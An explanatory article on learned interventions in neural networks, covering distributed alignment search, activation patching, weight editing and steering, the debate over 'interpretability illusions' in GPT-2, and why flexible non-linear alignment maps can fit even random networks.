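# Can learned interventions on neural networks be limited to their intended effect without losing control?

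## What a learned intervention is and how its scope is measured

A learned intervention is a change to the inside of a neural network that a researcher finds by training or optimisation instead of writing it by hand. It can modify the network's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes while processing an input, or its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it computes those activations. Researchers use these interventions to study how a network arrives at an answer or to change its output, for example by correcting a fact or making its tone less flattering.

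Both groups face the same difficulty. An optimiser with enough freedom can often produce the rewarded output by exploiting structure the network does not normally use, or by shifting behaviour that nobody meant to change. Limiting the optimiser to simple changes, or to changes in one place, may reduce these unwanted effects, but it may also block part of the intended one. Each restriction therefore has to be checked for how much it reduces control, meaning the ability to produce the intended change.

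### Swapping part of an activation

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. As *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes, this vector starts as an embedding of the token and its position, and each layer reads it and adds its own output to it. In Llama3-8B, a mid-sized open model, the vector is 4,096 numbers long. Everything a layer contributes passes through the residual stream, which makes it a convenient place to intervene.

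The simplest experiment, called an interchange intervention or activation patching, uses two inputs, a base and a source. The experimenter runs the network on the source and records the activation at one layer and position. They then run it on the base, replace the activation at that site with the recorded one, and let the remaining layers finish. If the answer changes to what the source would suggest, something at that site affects the answer. The experimenter could instead set the site to zero or add noise, but *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) points out that copying from a real run gives the component a value it would take on some input. Zero is arbitrary by comparison, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they used it.

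Copying the entire activation (whole-state patching) involves no learning. It is also crude. The vector at the last token of a city's name carries the city's country, its language, its time zone and much else, and the copy moves all of it at once. To move only one of these, the experimenter copies only some directions:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + R^{\top}\left(R\,h_{\text{source}} - R\,h_{\text{base}}\right)$$

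$R$ is a matrix whose $k$ rows are perpendicular unit vectors, and $k$ is usually far smaller than the number of entries in $h$. Multiplying $R$ by an activation gives the activation's coordinates along those $k$ directions. The bracket is the source's coordinates minus the base's, and $R^{\top}$ turns this difference back into a full-length vector to add to the base. The result matches the source along the $k$ directions and the base in every direction perpendicular to them. If $k$ equals the number of entries in $h$, the formula reduces to whole-state patching.

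In an example from *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the base prompt is "Vienna is in" and the source prompt is "I love Paris". Suppose $R$ spans the directions that encode a city's country. The experimenter copies the coordinates of "Paris" along those directions into the activation at "nna", the last token of "Vienna", and the network completes the base prompt with "France". If $R$ encodes only the country, the network should still give Vienna's latitude when asked for it. The paper's main experiments used subspaces of 128 dimensions out of 4,096.

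### Distributed alignment search

Finding $R$ is the hard part. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposed distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds $R$ by gradient descent. Its example is a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers "true" when its two hidden units sum to more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1.

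DAS starts with a hypothesis about the computation, written as a small algorithm. For this network, the hypothesis is that the hidden layer holds the first and second inputs as separate variables, which the network then combines.

The hypothesis supplies counterfactual labels. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), the algorithm returns "false" for the base on its own. Replacing the base's value of the first variable with the source's gives two 1s, so the algorithm returns "true", and that becomes the label for this pair.

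The swap can also be run on the network itself, whose weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden unit mixes both of them. The base gives hidden values of −0.34 and 0.94, and the source gives 0.60 and 1.28. Copying the first unit across produces 0.60 and 0.94, which sum to 1.54, and the network answers "false", although the hypothesis predicts "true". If the experimenter instead undoes the rotation, copies the first coordinate, and then rotates back, the hidden values become 0.60 and 1.28. These sum to 1.88, and the network answers "true", as predicted. The first swap failed because the variable lies along a direction that does not line up with either unit.

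In a real network nobody knows the angle in advance, so DAS learns it. It starts from some rotation, performs the swap on many pairs, measures how far the network's outputs are from the counterfactual labels using cross-entropy loss, and adjusts the rotation to reduce that loss. The network's weights and the hypothesis stay fixed, so training changes only which directions are copied.

The score for the result is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. Over $N$ pairs of a base $b$ and a source $s$,

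$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{network}_{b\leftarrow s}(b) = \text{hypothesis}_{b\leftarrow s}(b)\right]$$

where the subscript marks the swap and the bracket counts 1 when the two answers agree. On a task that asks whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation (both equal or both unequal), Geiger and colleagues reached an IIA of 100%, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons got no further than 60%. They computed those figures on the pairs that trained the rotation, though. A stricter test holds pairs back. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, do this in two ways: one split keeps a quarter of the entities (cities, say) for the final test, and the other keeps a quarter of the prompt templates.

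In DAS, the experimenter chooses the number of dimensions $k$ and in principle has to try every value. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns $k$ along with the rotation, using soft masks that harden into a sharp boundary during training. This made the search practical on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

An IIA also needs a baseline. When Wu and colleagues replaced the learned rotation with a random one, IIA was still about 50% on two of their hypotheses and about 60% on two others. Many swaps leave the correct answer unchanged, and on those pairs even an intervention with no effect counts as correct.

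### Weight edits and steering

A weight edit is permanent, unlike an activation swap, which lasts for one run. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, a well-known editor that can make a model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. ROME treats one weight matrix $W$ in the middle of the network as a lookup table that takes a vector $k_*$ representing "Space Needle" and returns a vector of recalled properties. It optimises a new result vector $v_*$ that makes the network output "Paris", then solves for the altered matrix $\hat{W}$ that satisfies $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ while disturbing the table's other entries as little as possible. The solution has a closed form and adds a rank-one matrix to $W$, which is about the simplest change a matrix can undergo. Some later editors also confine the update to a null space, the directions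 in which the inputs to be protected have no component.

Steering leaves the weights alone and needs no source run. The operator adds a fixed direction $v$ to the activation while the model writes, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, and the number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers commonly fit the direction from contrasting prompts, some that show the behaviour and some that do not. It is cheap, and the operator can turn it up, down or off. It is also rather blunt. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, 2026) 

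measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three language models, and found that steering rarely changes only the intended one.

### Measuring scope and control

The scope of an intervention is the behaviours it is meant to change and the inputs on which it is meant to change them. Control is how reliably and strongly it produces the intended change within that scope, and a side effect is any change outside it. Each field has its own names for these.

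The RAVEL benchmark tests swaps on entities with several attributes each. A city, for example, has a country, a language, a continent, a time zone, a latitude and a longitude. Suppose the target is the continent, the base entity is Paris and the source is Tokyo. After the swap, "Paris is in the continent of" should yield "Asia". The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as intended. "People in Paris speak" should still yield "French", and the Isolate score is the share of such answers that stay the same, averaged over the other attributes. The main score, Disentangle, is the average of Cause and Isolate. On Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues report about 40% for whole-state patching, about 57% for DAS, and 60 to 66% for a version of DAS that they also trained to leave the other attributes unchanged.

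The Disentangle score can be misleading because it averages Cause and Isolate. An intervention that did nothing would score close to 0 on Cause and close to 100 on Isolate, for an average of about 50, which is higher than the score for whole-state patching. One variant that Sun and colleagues trained on all kinds of entity at once changed the targeted attribute of Nobel laureates in only 2.0% of cases and left the others alone in 98.8%, yet its average over the benchmark was 54.8%. The two scores are more informative when reported separately, because they show the trade-off between them. As Huang and colleagues widened the subspace from about 1% of the dimensions to about half, Cause generally rose and Isolate fell. No supervised method they tried could separate certain pairs of attributes, such as country and language. This may be due more to how the network stores cities than to a failing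 of the methods.

Weight edits have three standard measures. Efficacy is whether the edit works on the prompt it was made for. Generalisation is whether it carries over to other inputs within its scope, and locality (Meng and colleagues call it specificity) is whether everything outside that scope stays the same. Some definitions of generalisation are more demanding than others. *SCAN* (2026) defines it as the edit working on prompts that mean the same as the original, while *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) requires the model to extend the new knowledge to unseen, complex tasks. By the second definition, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France.

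Measured locality depends heavily on which outside inputs the tester picks. When Meng and colleagues applied ordinary fine-tuning at one layer of GPT-2 XL, accuracy on randomly drawn unrelated facts only fell from 24.2% to 23.2%. But on neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer was true and should have stayed true, the share of correct preferences fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. On GPT-J, a larger model, fine-tuning reached 100% efficacy and 96.6% on paraphrases, but only 10.3% on neighbours. The plain average of those three scores is 69%, but Meng and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which is 25.5% because it falls towards the lowest score.

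Steering has no such standard set of three measures. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares efficacy on the target behaviour with side effects on language quality, task capabilities, and safety and reliability. Efficacy and side effects both generally grow with the strength of the intervention, so a single figure measured at one strength is not very informative.

### Explaining a network and controlling it

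How much these scores prove depends on whether the intervention is meant to explain the network or to control it. An explanation has to show what the network itself does, but a method of control only has to work where its builder intended and have no effect elsewhere. For example, steering with a direction the network never uses might control the network well, even though it would be a bad explanation.

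High accuracy does not show that the first purpose has been met. Geiger and colleagues studied a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, in cases where the answer depends on whether one word entails another, as "taxi" entails "car". DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for "the first word entails the second", with an IIA of 100%. They then trained another rotation inside that subspace, and it split almost perfectly into the identities of the individual words. The network had stored the identities of both words there, and the swap had moved them together. Muratore and Mathis (2026) note in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that IIA compares only final answers and does not check the hypothesised algorithm itself. A swap can even succeed through a pathway unrelated to the variable in question.

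A good explanation does not guarantee control either. Muratore and Mathis trained a subspace together with a controller, a small linear map that writes a requested answer into the subspace with no source input. On a multiple-choice task in Gemma-2 2B, the model gave the requested answer for 94.8% of held-out requests. The same controller reached 81.7% inside a DAS subspace of the same size, 83.9% inside a subspace of principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), and 34.2% inside a random subspace. The directions DAS identified as carrying the variable therefore gave no better control over it than principal components, which are chosen without a hypothesis about the variable. This result comes from one site in one small model, but it is a reason to measure control separately instead of inferring it from a localisation score.

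### The Mary and John task

Researchers often test these methods on indirect object identification, a task that uses a single sentence pattern. The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues chose this task because a short procedure solves it: find the names, drop the one that appears twice, and output the other. The right answer is a single token, and the experimenter can freely vary the names, places and objects.

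Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the gap between the scores the network gives to the two names before it converts scores into probabilities. Over 100,000 examples, the 12-layer GPT-2 small preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time, with an average gap of 3.56. Both figures compare only the two names and ignore every other word. When Mueller and colleagues had the model produce its highest-ranked token on their own set of sentences, it was right 92% of the time. The logit difference is useful for judging interventions because a swap that only partly works still shrinks it.

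The choice of source sentence matters as much as the measure. Mueller and colleagues observe that replacing one of the names with a random third name changes the task into choosing the right name over a random one, which the network may do through a different mechanism. Interventions can also activate components that the network doesn't use in an ordinary run. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. When they knocked out the heads that normally copy "Mary" to the output, other heads that had not been copying the name began to do so.

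## How a learned direction can change the output through a path the network does not use

A learned swap can bring an idle part of the network into use, much as knocking out attention heads did on the Mary and John task, but this is harder to notice because the answer changes as the hypothesis predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explained how this happens and called it an interpretability illusion. A group that included the developers of DAS replied that it is not an illusion. If Makelov and colleagues are right, a learned direction that produces the predicted answers is weak evidence of how the network computes them, and researchers need to restrict where and how they search. Some of those restrictions would make them miss real structure if the critics are right.

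### A network with three hidden units

The network in their example takes one number $x$, multiplies it by the input weights (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden values, and adds these up using the output weights (0, 2, 1):

$$x \;\mapsto\; h = (x,\ 0,\ x) \;\mapsto\; y = 0\cdot x + 2\cdot 0 + 1\cdot x = x$$

The network returns its input, $x$. The third unit carries $x$ from input to output. The first unit also holds a copy of $x$, but its output weight is 0, so the copy does not affect the output. The second unit has a strong connection to the output, but its value is 0 for every input.

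A base input of 1 gives hidden values (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Copying the third unit's value from the source to the base gives (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. A swap that transfers $x$ should produce this output.

The second swap copies along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves out the third unit. The source's coordinate along $v$ is $5/\sqrt{2}$ and the base's is $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the swap adds $(4/\sqrt{2})v = (2, 2, 0)$ to the base, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is $0\cdot 3 + 2\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 1 = 5$, the same as after the first swap, although the third unit still holds the base's value of 1. The two swaps agree for every pair of inputs, so both directions would have an IIA of 100%.

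The direction $v$ combines two directions that have no effect on their own. Makelov and colleagues call a subspace causally disconnected if setting it to any value leaves the output unchanged, which is true of the first unit. They call a subspace dormant if swapping in its values from other ordinary inputs makes almost no difference, but some other value would change the output substantially, which is true of the second unit. Copying the first unit alone gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, copying the second alone changes nothing, and copying both as separate coordinates still gives an output of 1. The swap along $v$ changes the two units together, so a difference in the disconnected unit moves the dormant unit away from 0. No input can produce the resulting state, (3, 2, 1).

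The equal weights in $v$ maximize the effect. If a direction has weight $\cos\alpha$ on the disconnected part and $\sin\alpha$ on the dormant part, the swap picks up the difference between the inputs in proportion to $\cos\alpha$ and writes it into the dormant part in proportion to $\sin\alpha$. The effect is therefore proportional to $\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$, which is largest at 45 degrees, where the two weights are equal. A search for the strongest effect through such a path should find a roughly equal mixture.

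### The search in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in a real model, using the Mary and John task. According to Wang and colleagues, four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal to the residual stream at the last token. The signal depends on whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 read it and copy the other name.

The MLP of layer 8 sits between them. An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token position separately. In GPT-2 small, it computes 3,072 hidden numbers, multiplies them by an output matrix $W_{out}$ to get 768 numbers, and adds these to the residual stream. Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from this MLP to the task, which made it a good place to look for a false positive. It also has many disconnected directions, because the hidden numbers can reach the output only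 through $W_{out}$, whose null space has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total.

The researchers used DAS to train one direction in the MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. The base and source sentences differed only in whether they opened with "Mary and John" or "John and Mary", and John gave the book in both. A swap that transfers the order should change the model's answer from "Mary" to "John". The researchers trained the directions on two sentence templates and tested them on a third, with new names, objects and places, so a direction that worked only on the training sentences would have failed.

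Their main measure was the percentage fall in the logit difference between the two names. A value of 0% means the swap left the difference unchanged on average, 100% means the model no longer favored the right name, and a negative value means the swap made the model favor the right name more strongly. They also measured how often the model answered with the repeated name, which is the IIA for this task.

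| What the experimenters swapped | Fall in logit difference | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its part outside the null space | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its part inside the null space | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part outside the null space | 127.5% | 63.1% |
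| Its part inside the null space | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Swapping the entire MLP activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but swapping one learned direction out of the 3,072 removed nearly half of that preference.

The rows for the two parts come from the test that Makelov and colleagues propose for detecting a dormant path. They split a direction $v$ into a part $v_n$ inside the null space of $W_{out}$ and a part $v_r$ perpendicular to it, in what mathematicians call the row space, the set of directions to which the matrix responds. If $\Delta$ is the source activation minus the base activation, the swap changes the MLP's output by

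$$\left(v_n\cdot\Delta + v_r\cdot\Delta\right)W_{out}\,v_r$$

The term $v_n\cdot\Delta$ measures how the inputs differ along $v_n$, which $W_{out}$ normally discards, but in the swap it helps determine how far the output moves along $W_{out}v_r$. If the swap still works along $v_r$ alone, this term was not needed. For the learned MLP direction, dropping the term cut the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%.

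Other measurements fit the same account. The two parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the toy calculation predicts, and the null-space part separated the two name orders much more clearly. The MLP's output along the direction that the name-copying heads read depended little on name order in ordinary runs, but strongly and with the opposite sign after the swap. The effect also occurred with more than one direction. Swapping a learned 100-dimensional subspace in the MLP reduced the logit difference by 62%, but only by 17% when the experimenters split each direction into its two parts and swapped the parts as independent coordinates.

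They also tried an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its output had the same size as the real one's. They trained a direction in its activations, made the swap along that direction, and added the resulting change in output to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than the direction learned in the trained MLP did. The effect seems to depend on the MLP's position between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it.

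### The residual-stream direction

Removing the null-space part weakened the direction in the residual stream far less, reducing its effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues judged this direction highly faithful to the model's computation, and two other findings supported that judgment. First, they used the attention scores of the name-copying heads to calculate the direction to which those heads are most sensitive. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. Second, the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as the source of the signal were the only ones whose output along the learned direction depended on name order.

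The null space in these rows is an approximation, because each direction in the residual stream after layer 8 can be read by at least one later component. The test uses the 576 dimensions left over after removing the 192 that three name-copying heads use to decide where to attend. Swapping the part that lies in those 576 dimensions still had an effect of 13.9%, while swapping a disconnected direction would have no effect. The comparison with the MLP is useful, but the two tests are not equally strict.

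### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such swaps work as described and expect them to be common, but object to calling them illusions. To support this objection, they first run the test on the toy network's third unit, which plainly carries the signal.

The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the row space is the line through that vector. The third unit, which is the signal unit, is the direction (0, 0, 1). It splits into (0, 0.4, 0.2) in the row space and (0, −0.4, 0.8) in the null space. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping along the whole direction gives an output of 5. Along the row-space part alone, the inputs differ by 0.8, so the swap moves the hidden values by (0, 0.32, 0.16) and the output rises only to 1.8. Four fifths of the effect is lost, so by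 this test even the signal unit would be an illusion.

They argue that a good representation will usually lie partly in a null space, the set of directions that later layers ignore. The activations that inputs can produce occupy only part of the activation space (in the toy network, the multiples of (1, 0, 1)), and nothing in training forces that part to avoid the null space. This fits the dimensions of GPT-2's MLP, where a random direction would have about 0.87 of its length in the null space of $W_{out}$, more than the 0.65 of the disputed direction. A null-space part is therefore not suspicious in itself.

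They also argue that a network can compute the same thing in two ways. Rotating the first two hidden units of the toy network by 45 degrees makes $v$ one of the coordinates and leaves the third unit unchanged. The three coordinates now contribute $x$, $-x$ and $x$ to the output, which still sum to $x$. Replacing the first contribution with the source's value gives $x' - x + x = x'$, and replacing the last also gives $x'$. On this description, $v$ carries one genuine copy of the input and the third unit carries another. The description also correctly predicts that swapping the middle coordinate in the numerical example gives $1 - 5 + 1 = -3$.

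Wu and colleagues think the search in GPT-2's MLP failed, because it reached an IIA of at most 4.2% in a model that gets the task right 91.6% of the time. When they ran DAS themselves, they reached an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, close to the original figures. They also distrust the logit difference as a measure. If a swap lowers the probability of one name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, but the model's answer stays the same.

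In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues swapped activations in the MLPs of GPT-2 XL to try to make the model complete facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, with the wrong city. Swapping along the learned directions often changed the answer, while swapping the whole MLP activation or only the row-space part had little effect. But they had trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object, fairly by the usual standards of machine learning, that such a direction only has to return the source's answer for the one pair it was trained on, and would probably not work on others.

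### Which arguments hold up

The figure of 1.8 depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues define their test as a swap along the line that the row-space part spans, which requires scaling that part to unit length first. For the toy network, this gives $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$. The hidden values then move by (0, 1.6, 0.8), and the output is $1 + 3.2 + 0.8 = 5$, so the signal unit keeps its whole effect. Wu and colleagues suggest in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this example it removes the loss.

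Rescaling doesn't fix the test in the toy network, because the disputed direction $v$ also gives 5 after rescaling. Without rescaling, $v$ gives 2.6, which makes it look better than the signal unit. With a single output, the row space is one line, so all directions that have a row-space part have the same one after rescaling. GPT-2's MLP has a row space of 768 dimensions, so the row-space parts of different directions can still differ after rescaling. Rescaling also favours the learned direction there, because it multiplies the change that a row-space part of length 0.75 makes to the MLP's output by about 1.8. The effect on the logit difference was still only 13.5%.

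Wu and colleagues' broader objection does survive, though, and the definitions themselves are enough to show it. The signal unit can be written as

$$(0, 0, 1) = \tfrac{1}{3}(1, -1, 2) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 1, 1)$$

The vector (1, −1, 2) is perpendicular to the output weights, so it is disconnected. The vector (−1, 1, 1) is perpendicular to every activation the inputs produce but not to the output weights, so it is dormant. The two vectors are perpendicular to each other. The signal unit is therefore a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction, the same property that made $v$ look suspicious. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they rotate the hidden layer so that $v$ carries the signal and these two vectors become the disconnected and dormant units. They describe the distinction in the toy network as artificial. The example proves that a swap can work by coupling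 two such directions, but it can't show which direction the network itself uses.

To decide that, we need a reason to prefer some coordinates over others. There is none in the toy network, because its three units belong to one layer and any rotation of them is equally good. Makelov and colleagues argue that GPT-2 is different. Its residual stream corresponds to the third unit and carries the signal past the MLP, while the disconnected and dormant directions lie inside the MLP. The rotation from their appendix would have to mix MLP activations with residual-stream activations. They think this would produce worse explanations, because attention heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work, but they concede that the word "illusory" becomes "much more tenuous" for anyone who allows such mixing.

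That defence does not cover the $x - x + x$ description. The rotation behind it mixes only the first two units, so its counterpart in GPT-2 would stay inside the MLP. The MLP would then contain two subspaces that both encode the name order and whose effects cancel. Swapping the whole activation would change both together and have almost no effect, as the experiment found. Makelov and colleagues admit that they cannot rule this out, but they give three reasons to think it unlikely. First, strong features that cancel almost exactly should be rare. Second, if their account is right, a similar direction exists in every MLP that lies between two components connected through the residual stream, and it would be surprising if all of those MLPs were involved in the task. Third, DAS finds such a direction even in an MLP with random weights.

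The result with random weights seems the most persuasive of these. Training cannot have built a cancelling pair into random matrices, so DAS succeeding at such a site is poor evidence that the network learned anything there. The real MLP may still make a small, genuine contribution to the task.

The argument over measures is more evenly balanced. Wu and colleagues treat an IIA near zero as a sign that a component holds no relevant structure. But in their experiments, each attention head in layer 8 scored 0% on its own, and heads 6 and 10 together stayed below 20%, although Wang and colleagues had identified those two as sources of the name-order signal. Wu and colleagues concluded that the signal is spread across heads. A low IIA in one MLP could have the same explanation. Makelov and colleagues defend the logit difference on roughly these grounds, arguing that a component responsible for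 half of the shift matters even if it can't change the answer alone. In their experiment, the model's average logit difference was about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1 for the right name, so a fall of 46.7% would still leave odds of roughly 6 to 1.

However, a researcher who scored the MLP direction by IIA would have seen only 4.2% and rejected it. The MLP direction worked on new sentences but rarely changed the answer, while the directions for facts changed the answer but were not tested on new facts. Neither experiment produced a direction that has a high IIA on held-out inputs and works through a dormant path, which is the result that would worry a DAS user most. On the paper's evidence, the danger is mainly for people who rely on partial shifts in the logits or train on very few examples.

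### The dispute since 2024

The two sides later moved somewhat closer. The conference version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), adds Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS and co-wrote the reply, as a co-author. This version keeps the GPT-2 figures and the word "illusion", but adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. It also calls the residual stream a safer place for such searches, because no parallel route at the same token position competes with a swap there.

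*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) responds to this warning by defending its subspace swaps on the grounds that they take place in the residual stream and that its method chooses subspaces for their independence from one another rather than the size of their effect. A direction like $v$ would fail the independence criterion, because the space perpendicular to it also varies with the input and the two are strongly dependent.

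Nobody has settled whether "illusion" is the right word. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-documented case as "interesting evidence of latent causal structure". In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare learned swaps with whole-state patching and relate some of the learned swaps' excess effect to hidden pathways that altered activations can open, but they state that the comparison "does not settle this question". It cannot, because the size of an effect does not reveal its path. In GPT-2, the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful also has a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%), and in the toy network $v$ has exactly the same effect as copying all three units.

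The dispute matters less for control. Makelov and colleagues show that rank-one weight edits are closely related to swaps along a single direction, so an edit can also succeed through a dormant path. They don't consider this a flaw, but it means that a successful edit doesn't prove the model had stored the fact in the edited layer.

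## How flexible the learned map may be

DAS looks only for linear directions, and even intervening on these can change the output through a path the network does not normally use. A more flexible map can find variables that a linear one misses, but it can also perform more of the computation itself, so that a high score reflects the map more than the network.

The flexibility lies in the alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that re-expresses an activation so that separate coordinates stand for separate variables. Write $\phi(h) = (z, r)$, where $z$ holds the coordinates assigned to the variable of interest and $r$ holds the rest. A swap takes $z$ from the source and $r$ from the base, then converts the result back into an activation:

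$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\left(z_{\text{source}},\ r_{\text{base}}\right)$$

Without a swap, $\phi^{-1}$ undoes $\phi$ and the network runs as usual.

### Identity, linear and non-linear maps

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of map, each based on a different assumption about how networks store information. The identity map leaves the activation unchanged, so a swap copies individual neurons. It can find a variable only if the network stores that variable in dedicated neurons, an assumption known as the privileged bases hypothesis.

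A linear map, such as the rotation DAS learns, assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that each variable occupies a linear subspace. This subspace may involve many neurons.

Non-linear maps can bend the space as well as rotate it. Suppose a network stores one variable as the length of a two-number vector and another as its direction. No linear subspace isolates the length, but polar coordinates do. If the base is (3, 4) and the source is (0, 10), replacing the base's length of 5 with the source's length of 10 while keeping the base's direction gives (6, 8). Under the non-linear representation hypothesis, variables may take any such form. For their non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues trained reversible residual networks (RevNets), which are small neural networks with an exact inverse. Adding layers or widening them makes the map more flexible.

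### Why an unrestricted map fits everything

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect one exists between any algorithm that solves a task and any network that solves it too. "Perfect" means that every swap of values taken from real inputs gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The proof needs five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them one by one. This is true of text and of digital images.
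2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer. The paper proves that transformers with random weights meet this condition with probability 1, if one ignores rounding.
3. At every layer, for each possible answer, some activation makes the network give that answer without a tie.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
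5. The network answers every ordinary input correctly.

None of these assumptions concerns how the network arrives at its answers.

The map in the proof works like a lookup table. For a single layer and an algorithm with one variable there, the map can assign each input a unique number and store it in both $z$ and $r$, since the inputs are countable and no two share an activation. Input 17 becomes (17, 17) and input 42 becomes (42, 42). Swapping $z$ from input 42 into input 17 produces (42, 17). No input has this pair, so we can choose which activation $\phi^{-1}$ returns for it.

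The pair also identifies both inputs, so it determines what the algorithm would answer after this swap. Suppose the answer is "Mary". By the third assumption, there is an activation from which the network outputs "Mary", and the proof assigns (42, 17) to it. Small changes to that activation leave the answer the same, so uncountably many activations produce "Mary". Since there are only countably many pairs, the table can always give each pair its own activation. For algorithms with several steps, the proof repeats this layer by layer and uses the spare neurons to carry information forward.

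In this construction, the table does all the work of the algorithm. The network only turns a prepared activation into an answer.

### Maps trained on random networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but training might not produce it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on two tasks. One was the equality task from the original DAS experiments, in which a network determines whether two pairs of vectors are both equal or both unequal. Their network had three layers of 16 units and answered more than 99% of inputs correctly.

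With linear maps, IIA for the variables "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal" fell substantially in the third layer, as in the original work. A researcher might read this drop as a sign that the network represents those variables in earlier layers. But with non-linear maps, IIA was near-perfect in all three layers. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the most flexible map reached over 80% IIA in the first layer, on a task with two possible answers.

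The researchers ran the other task, the Mary and John task, on Pythia, a family of open language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The hypothesis had one variable, whether the repeated name came first or second. The models had 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and only the two larger ones learned the task. With random weights, models of all four sizes reached an IIA of 100%. The fully trained 31M and 70M models also aligned with the algorithm, but less accurately than with random weights. The researchers suggest that the activations of small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes it harder for the map to extract the relevant information. Whatever the reason, a score is a poor measure of what training produced if it is higher before training than afterward.

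The theorem does not cover these random models, because they can't do the task and so violate the fifth assumption. They can still score 100% because IIA is measured only on altered runs. The map leaves ordinary runs unchanged, so it cannot correct them, but it can turn a swapped activation into one that makes even a random network give the right name.

Training reduced how flexible the map had to be. The 410M model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet reached near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the random one, and a four-layer RevNet mostly did too, apart from a dip at step 1,000. RevNets of one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy.

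No map worked for one algorithm, which copies the first vector of the equality task into a variable and compares the vectors afterwards. IIA stayed near 50% with identity, linear and non-linear maps, although the theorem guarantees a perfect map if its assumptions hold. Sutter and colleagues found that the RevNet did not exceed 55% even on its own training examples when there were 1.28 million of them, but exceeded 99% when there were only 1,000. The map was evidently too small to memorize the larger set.

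They also found that the network had kept the first vector, since no two of 1.28 million sampled inputs had the same activation, but it had moved inputs with the same two equality values very close together. In the third layer, the smallest distance between such inputs was about 45 times smaller than the smallest distance between inputs whose equality values differed. Among the raw inputs, the ratio was only about 2. The RevNet could not separate inputs that the network had nearly merged, so a non-linear map of limited size can still reject some hypotheses.

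### Why held-out data does not settle the matter

The high scores on random networks came from held-out inputs, so testing on new inputs does not prevent them, even though a lookup table should fail on inputs it has not stored. In the equality task, the vectors consist of random real numbers, so the test vectors had almost certainly never appeared in training, and IIA on the random network was still above 80%.

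A map can generalise because it has learned part of the task. The first layer of a random network preserves most of the information in its input, so a RevNet used as the map can learn to compute from that layer whether two vectors are equal, including for new vectors. Testing on held-out inputs guards against memorisation, but it doesn't show whether the network or the map computes the variable.

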